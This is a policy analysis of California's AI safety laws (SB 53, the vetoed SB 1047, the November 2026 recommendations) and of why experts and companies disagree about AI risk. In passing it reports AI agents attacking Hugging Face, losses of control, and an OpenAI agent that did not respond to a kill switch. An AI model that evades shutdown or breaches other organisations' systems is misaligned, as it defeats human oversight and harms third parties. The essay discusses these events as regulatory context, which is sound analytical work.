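The Carnegie report is well informed, partly because many of its contributors have worked closely with the institutions involved. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the 2025 report that first set out California's approach, has since joined Anthropic. Michael Chen now works at the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. Dean Ball, a member of the advisory group, now works at OpenAI. Stephen Clare and Alasdair Phillips-Robins have moved to Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder. The Carnegie report says all five completed their work on it before these moves. These links are a reason to look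 for independent evidence before accepting its favorable view of SB 53 as a first step, but they don't discredit its practical advice.

### Has SB 53 led to stronger laws?

SB 53's clearest effect has been on other legislation, but it hasn't always made that legislation stricter. Illinois added audits to California's approach, but New York dropped its ban on unreasonably risky releases when it adopted that approach.

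In February, State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, said it was too soon to judge the law. He expected audit requirements to return under California's next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). California laid some of the groundwork before then by adopting two laws on AI auditing in September, SB 813 and AB 1405, but neither requires a frontier developer to hire an auditor.

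On September 18, Newsom ordered state agencies to prepare stronger rules. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) directed them to consider whether large developers should have verification organizations working inside their laboratories, whether those organizations should check the developers' safety documents, and whether every frontier model needs a tested "kill switch". It also called for a new definition of critical safety incident that would cover the recent losses of control. The state has until May 1, 2027, to publish the procedures and criteria for becoming a verifier.

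The resulting recommendations came out on November 18. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes four main changes: state safety standards, continuing outside oversight, emergency shutdown powers, and authority to limit recursive self-improvement. *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (CalMatters) has more details.

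| | SB 53 now | November recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| **Safety standards** | Each large developer writes its own | The state sets a minimum |
| **Outside checks** | Developers describe any they use | Licensed organizations test models during training, development and deployment |
| **Incident deadline** | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 48 hours for most critical incidents |
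| **Loss of control** | Reportable if someone dies or is injured, with a separate rule for some deception | Reportable even if nobody is hurt |
| **Emergency shutdown** | No state power | The state can order one |
| **Recursive self-improvement** | No specific limit | Developers disclose the computing power they use for it, and the state can cap it |
| **Whistleblowers** | Certain current employees | Also contractors and former employees |

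The plan therefore includes all five kinds of provision, from disclosure to a limit on the pace of development. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, an emergency order would take effect immediately, but a developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the danger and lift the order once the danger passed. The emergency office would then investigate what happened.

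Under the limit on self-improvement described in Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, companies would report every quarter how they divided their computing power, including the share they used for AI systems doing AI research. The state could cap that share if it judged the risk unacceptable. Wiblin, who hosts the *80,000 Hours* podcast, supports the plan but warns that the law would need to define AI research carefully, because companies could otherwise relabel the work. California would also need evidence that a particular cap's reduction in danger outweighed the delay to useful research, including safety research.

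The plan also addresses a weakness in voluntary auditing. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors face "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories so they can keep working with them. The recommendations would let the state revoke the license of an auditor that wasn't independent enough. They also suggest that officials could assign auditors to companies, so that a company couldn't choose a lenient one.

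SB 53 is probably only partly responsible for these proposals. Newsom's executive order cites attacks by AI agents and apparent attempts to use AI to make biological weapons, and those events would have created pressure for new rules anyway. SB 53 did provide definitions to amend and an office that already handled incident reports. It also directs the Department of Technology to recommend updates every year (Governor of California, 2025), but the November plan came from a separate process that Newsom started after the incidents, with help from four outside experts.

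None of the plan is law. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026). The praise in that article is weak evidence of the plan's chances, because the governor's office collected it. Becerra's own statement is better evidence. Wiblin notes that it mentioned standards, independent verification, incident reporting and shutdowns, but not the cap on recursive self-improvement. Of the plan's measures, that cap would most directly constrain the leading companies' research, so its omission may be an early sign that the legislature will drop it.

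Companies could also challenge a new law in court. Wiblin expects them to argue that it violates free speech, regulates activity outside California or allows shutdowns without due process. Even without a court challenge, a new law would need more qualified evaluators than now exist.

Timing may matter as much as content. A law that California passes in its ordinary 2027 session would normally take effect in January 2028. At METR's doubling time of 131 days, AI agents would by then be able to complete tasks about eight times as long as they can now. An urgency bill could take effect as soon as the governor signed it, but would need two-thirds of both houses. Democrats have that many seats, but some might not support the strongest provisions. A bill passed in a special session would need only a simple majority, but would take effect about three months after the session ended.

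## Do different threat models explain the disagreement, or do interests and values?

When California's legislators take up the November recommendations in 2027, they will probably hear many of the arguments people made about SB 1047 in 2024. The main supporters and opponents of that bill explained their positions in letters, so readers can compare their reasons. The letters show what people were willing to argue in public, though other motives may have mattered more.

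### What each side argued about SB 1047

SB 1047's best-known academic supporters based their case mainly on the threat from AI. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) warned that people could use AI to attack critical infrastructure or develop weapons, and that some catastrophic risks might emerge "within years, rather than decades". The professors called the bill the "bare minimum" because companies would assess their own risks and not need a license. They expected the costs to be low because the bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, and they saw no point in waiting for a gridlocked Congress.

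Anthropic (2024) was less sure. It declined to support the original bill, but after amendments in August it told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs". It thought models might allow serious misuse within one to three years. It valued requiring companies to publish a safety plan and be honest about it, but still worried that officials could intervene too readily before any harm had occurred. Current and former employees of leading AI companies also signed a statement supporting the bill, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024).

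Some opponents denied that the threat was large. NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), from a group of trade associations, called the harms "entirely theoretical" because nobody had yet used a frontier model to cause mass casualties. In a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, argued more carefully that the standard tests developers would need in order to comply with the bill did not exist yet, and that the bill largely ignored demonstrable harms such as discrimination and misinformation.

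Lofgren still objected to SB 1047 after the August amendments. Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) argued that the government should control the physical tools needed to make weapons. They added that a developer could release an open model from another state and Californians would download it. The two representatives therefore had a threat model, in which the bill would achieve little because releases could move to other states.

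The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) wrote mostly about costs. It expected the bill's thresholds to cover many start-ups within a few years and thought compliance would favor large companies with many lawyers. It also argued that the bill unconstitutionally burdened interstate commerce and that existing law banned making biological weapons and launching large cyberattacks. Fortune (2024) reported that the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li shared the concern about smaller developers.

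OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill on grounds of jurisdiction and competitiveness, arguing that federal agencies had the expertise to handle weapons risks and that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. State Senator Scott Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). That was nearly true, since OpenAI objected to state agencies enforcing the safety duties but said little against the duties themselves.

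In his veto message, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and he thought a California-only law might well be justified. He objected that a law aimed only at the most expensive models could create a false sense of security, because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also wanted any law to be based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems could do. In a statement published by the California State Senate, Wiener complained that the governor had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough.

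| | Threat | Cost | Evidence | Jurisdiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Bengio and colleagues** | Catastrophe possible within years | Low | Uncertain, but enough to justify testing | Congress is gridlocked |
| **Anthropic** | Serious misuse possible in one to three years | Manageable | Safety methods are immature, so rules should be flexible | Federal law might be best but would come too late |
| **OpenAI** | Not disputed | Slower innovation, lost talent | Little discussed | Federal government should lead |
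| **Lofgren and Eshoo** | Physical tools matter more than models | Harm to open-source developers and small companies | Too weak for a restrictive law | Congress should lead |
| **Andreessen Horowitz** | Existing law covers it | Heavy, especially for start-ups | No standard tests for auditors to use | State law would be unconstitutional |
| **Newsom** | Real, but smaller models matter too | Could curb innovation | Needs better analysis | State law may be justified |

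OpenAI and Anthropic both wrote on August 21, and neither denied the danger. Anthropic favored a state law largely because it doubted that Congress would act in time. An apparent dispute about federalism can therefore be partly about how soon the danger will arrive. People can also disagree about the danger and still agree on a law. The *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics* had signatories with "differing views" of the risks, but all of them wanted Newsom to sign.

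### Why do informed people disagree about the risk?

*The Economics of p(doom)* reports that experts' guesses at the chance that AI destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects range from zero (the computer scientist Yann LeCun) to about 50% (Hinton) to almost 100% (the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky). The most detailed attempt to explain such gaps is an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it in the spring of 2023, and Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

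The institute recruited 11 people who were sceptical of AI risk and 11 who were worried about it. Nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with excellent records at predicting events, and the other two were domain experts. The worried participants were experts referred by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and by others in the effective altruism movement. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. Both groups read, debated, and estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover.

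The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Little of this small convergence came from the debate, since many participants attributed their changes to other things. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates had become more hopeful about the response to the danger, citing the attention AI risk had begun to get from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4.

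Both groups also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. One of the best was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, would find that AI systems had dangerous autonomous abilities, such as evading shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, a reduction of roughly 5%.

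Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was not the main problem. They disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass people, how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. These are all part of a threat model, but events before 2030 will reveal little about most of them. The groups also started from different assumptions. The sceptics expected the world to change slowly and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps, while the worried participants thought of the many large animals that died out after humans arrived.

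Such stubbornness is common among experts. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations said somebody's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% gave a more complicated answer.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, found a similar split between a cluster who see AI as a controllable tool and another who see it as a potentially uncontrollable agent. The two clusters disagreed, among other things, about whether people can always switch off an AI that behaves badly. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), experts who wanted human-surpassing AI soon averaged 3.4, and those who never wanted it built averaged 1.8. The survey predates the incidents of 2026, including the one in which an OpenAI agent did not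 respond to a kill switch.

The least worried experts also knew the least about safety research. Among all respondents, 63% knew little or nothing about "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as self-preservation. Learning about such ideas may make people worry, or people who already worry may read about them. Only about one in ten of those invited replied, so the sample is a weak guide to the whole field.

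Experts and superforecasters disagree much less about smaller disasters. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel how likely an AI-driven event was to kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by 2050. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a median estimate of 62% among experts and 70% among superforecasters. The superforecasters were more pessimistic than the experts, although they made up most of the sceptics in the 2023 study. Members of the public put the chance at 35%.

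This number of deaths is close to SB 53's threshold, so people can agree about the kind of harm the law addresses even if they disagree about extinction. But the panel most often expected such events to come from cyberattacks and AI errors in critical infrastructure, followed by military systems. Many of those events could fall outside SB 53's definition, so two people could both expect a disaster of this size and still disagree about whether the law would help prevent it.

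The panel's estimates also depend on the speed of AI progress. The median expert put the chance that AI causes a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow until 2030 and 10% if it is rapid. That is a fivefold difference, but the two groups in the 2023 study still differed by a factor of more than 160 at the end on a related question. If these figures are a fair guide, expectations about speed explain some, but not most, of the disagreement about extreme outcomes.

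Track records don't settle who is right either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared forecasts made in 2022 with what had happened by mid-2025. On 38 questions, superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate.

### Whose position changed in 2026?

OpenAI made the most striking change. In August 2025, it asked Newsom to avoid state requirements that duplicated federal and international ones (OpenAI, 2025). On August 21, 2026, exactly two years after its letter opposing SB 1047, it asked California to strengthen SB 53. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* that OpenAI was the first major AI company to do so. OpenAI wanted developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could breach another organization's security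 and expose its confidential information.

OpenAI made the request about a month after disclosing the Hugging Face attack, which suggests that the attack changed its view. However, legislators had already held a hearing and a group of states was demanding information, so OpenAI also had a reason to help shape rules that looked increasingly likely. Its proposed definition was narrow enough that, although it fits the Hugging Face attack well, it might not cover agents that take over OpenAI's own research cluster without exposing anyone else's data.

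The attack alone cannot explain why OpenAI had also changed its mind about state laws, because a break-in at Hugging Face has no bearing on which level of government should regulate AI. Two more years without a federal law probably mattered more. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company hinted at this in its request by suggesting that state laws could become the basis of a national standard.

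Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk also responded favorably to Dario Amodei's September call for slower development. This is weaker evidence of a change of mind, because an executive gives up little by endorsing a joint slowdown while nobody has to slow down.

Newsom's position changed roughly as his veto message would suggest. In 2024 he accepted the danger but asked for better evidence. After the attacks of 2026, he proposed stronger rules, several of which resemble parts of the bill he had vetoed.

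By contrast, Representatives Lofgren and Ro Khanna told Mission Local that they did not regret opposing SB 1047. In 2024, they and six other California Democrats in the House had called the concerns behind it "hypothetical". Khanna said federal regulation was better and proposed a national institute to oversee reinforcement learning, which he blamed for OpenAI's incident. He evidently took the incident seriously, but it did not address his objection to a state law. In 2024 he had already agreed that legislation was necessary but doubted that this bill would work, according to SiliconANGLE (2024).

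When Lofgren welcomed the veto, she gave two reasons, that regulation should rest on empirical data and that it should be federal (House Science Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto*, 2024). The attack on Hugging Face is relevant only to the first, so someone who holds both objections could accept it as new evidence and still oppose the bill. But if Congress keeps failing to act, a preference for federal law becomes harder to defend as a way of reducing the risk.

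Wiener told Mission Local that events had proved him right. He has a good case on loss of control, which some opponents had dismissed as science fiction. But the attack did not test his critics' doubts about biological weapons or their concerns about the bill's cost to start-ups.

### Do interests explain the positions better?

If commercial interest drives companies' positions, companies should favor rules they already follow and oppose rules that cost them more than they cost their rivals. Their positions should also change with their place in the market, even when the evidence about danger stays the same. Differences in threat models alone would not produce either pattern.

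Karpf (2026) makes this case against Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* He argues that each of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic, partly because the government would require Anthropic's rivals to adopt tests and audits that Anthropic already uses. He believes Amodei is sincere but notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and concludes that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public".

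Karpf also doubts that evaluators who work inside an AI company would stay independent. He argues that if the company's investors pay them well, they depend on the people they are supposed to check, and if they earn a fifth of what the employees at the next desk earn, they will eventually apply for jobs there. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's audits of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal. He wants government to do more of the enforcement, so his argument supports distrusting self-regulation much more than it supports rejecting regulation.

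Amodei answered part of this objection in November, when he proposed making his plan law. The charge of opportunism also seems weaker because Anthropic predicted in its 2024 letter that more detailed rules might make sense in as little as two to three years. Amodei called for binding rules 22 months after that letter. But his proposals may still favor Anthropic, whatever his reasons for making them.

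A simple version of the interest account also does not easily explain why OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024. Anthropic's letter listed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as companies that already had safety plans like those the bill would require. By Karpf's reasoning, OpenAI should have welcomed a law that imposed such plans on everyone. The interest account explains Andreessen Horowitz's position more easily, since the firm disclosed investments in nearly 100 AI developers. Those investments are a reason to check the firm's cost estimates, but they do not make the estimates wrong.

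People who work in the AI industry seem to see the risks much as other experts do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) found no systematic differences between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy professionals. In Field's survey, industry staff averaged 3.6 out of 5 for agreement that people overstate catastrophic risks and academics averaged 3.3, a small gap given that only about 18 respondents came from industry. The roughly 10 safety researchers averaged 1.6, but they have a professional interest too, because their field matters more if the danger is real. Leaders of frontier AI companies, however, expect much faster progress than the median expert on the institute's panel. They may know more about unreleased models, but they also need to impress investors.

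If distrust explains some of the disagreement, people who distrust government should care a great deal about who enforces a rule, even if they accept its purpose. Andreessen Horowitz, for instance, objected to the "unchecked discretion" of the new state agency that SB 1047 would have created, and Anthropic became more favorable after amendments removed the agency and narrowed enforcement. People who distrust companies, such as Karpf, should want outside enforcement even if they think the danger is modest. People who expect officials to misuse a power or companies to evade a duty will also expect the same law to accomplish less.

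Political donations may follow a legislator's views rather than shape them. Mission Local reports that employees of Anthropic and OpenAI gave hundreds of thousands of dollars to support Wiener's 2026 run for Congress. He had introduced SB 1047 more than two years before that election, so the donors probably chose him because they already liked his views. Money can still affect the law without changing anyone's mind, because it helps decide which candidates win.

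### Who has to prove what?

Some of the disagreement would remain even if no one had a personal stake and everyone accepted the same threat model. One reason is the "evidence dilemma" of acting too early or too late. The International AI Safety Report, led by Bengio, warns that after a sudden leap in capabilities it might be too late to reduce the risk at all (quoted in Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53 (Wiener)*, 2025).

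People resolve this dilemma differently depending on who they think bears the burden of proof. The precautionary principle requires anyone who creates a possible grave danger to show that it is acceptably safe, while ordinary cost-benefit reasoning requires anyone who proposes a rule to show that it would prevent more harm than it causes. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* objected that the bill applied the precautionary principle by making developers guarantee that nobody could misuse their models. The objection was fair to an early draft, since no developer could guarantee that, but the final version banned only unreasonable risks.

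Both sides sometimes set the burden of proof so that they could hardly lose. NetChoice's demand for a real case of mass casualties would delay any law until after the disaster it was meant to prevent. Bengio and colleagues wrote that if the risks were science fiction, companies should not mind being accountable for them, but compliance costs money even if the danger is imaginary. Anthropic's 2024 proposal was more practical. It would require companies to have a safety process and disclose it, and would leave detailed rules until people know which precautions work.

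The strength of evidence required also depends on how bad the worst outcome is. One sceptic in the 2023 study wrote that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity called for the same policy response as a 25% chance. People who agree on the probabilities can still reach opposite conclusions because they weigh irreversible losses differently.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two legislators agree that there is a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe over the next decade, that it would do $1 trillion in damage, and that one in ten such catastrophes would be irreversible. They also agree that a proposed law would cost $2 billion and remove 5% of the risk, which lowers the chance of catastrophe by 1 in 2,000.

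One legislator counts every catastrophe as a $1 trillion loss, which puts the law's expected benefit at $500 million, so she votes against it. Her colleague considers an irreversible catastrophe 100 times as bad as one that society could recover from. That makes the average loss $10.9 trillion and the expected benefit about $5.5 billion, so he votes for the law. The law breaks even if an irreversible catastrophe is 31 times as bad as a recoverable one.

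| Weight on an irreversible catastrophe | Expected benefit at a 1% chance | Expected benefit at a 0.1% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.5 billion | $0.05 billion |
| 31 | $2 billion | $0.2 billion |
| 100 | $5.5 billion | $0.5 billion |

Probabilities still matter, because both legislators would reject the law if the chance of catastrophe were 0.1%. Better evidence about AI could bring their estimates of that chance closer together, but they couldn't determine by experiment how much worse an irreversible loss is.

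Irreversible losses can also count against a law. If a California safety rule delayed an AI system that would have helped find a cure, some patients would die waiting for the cure, and repealing the rule later would not help them.
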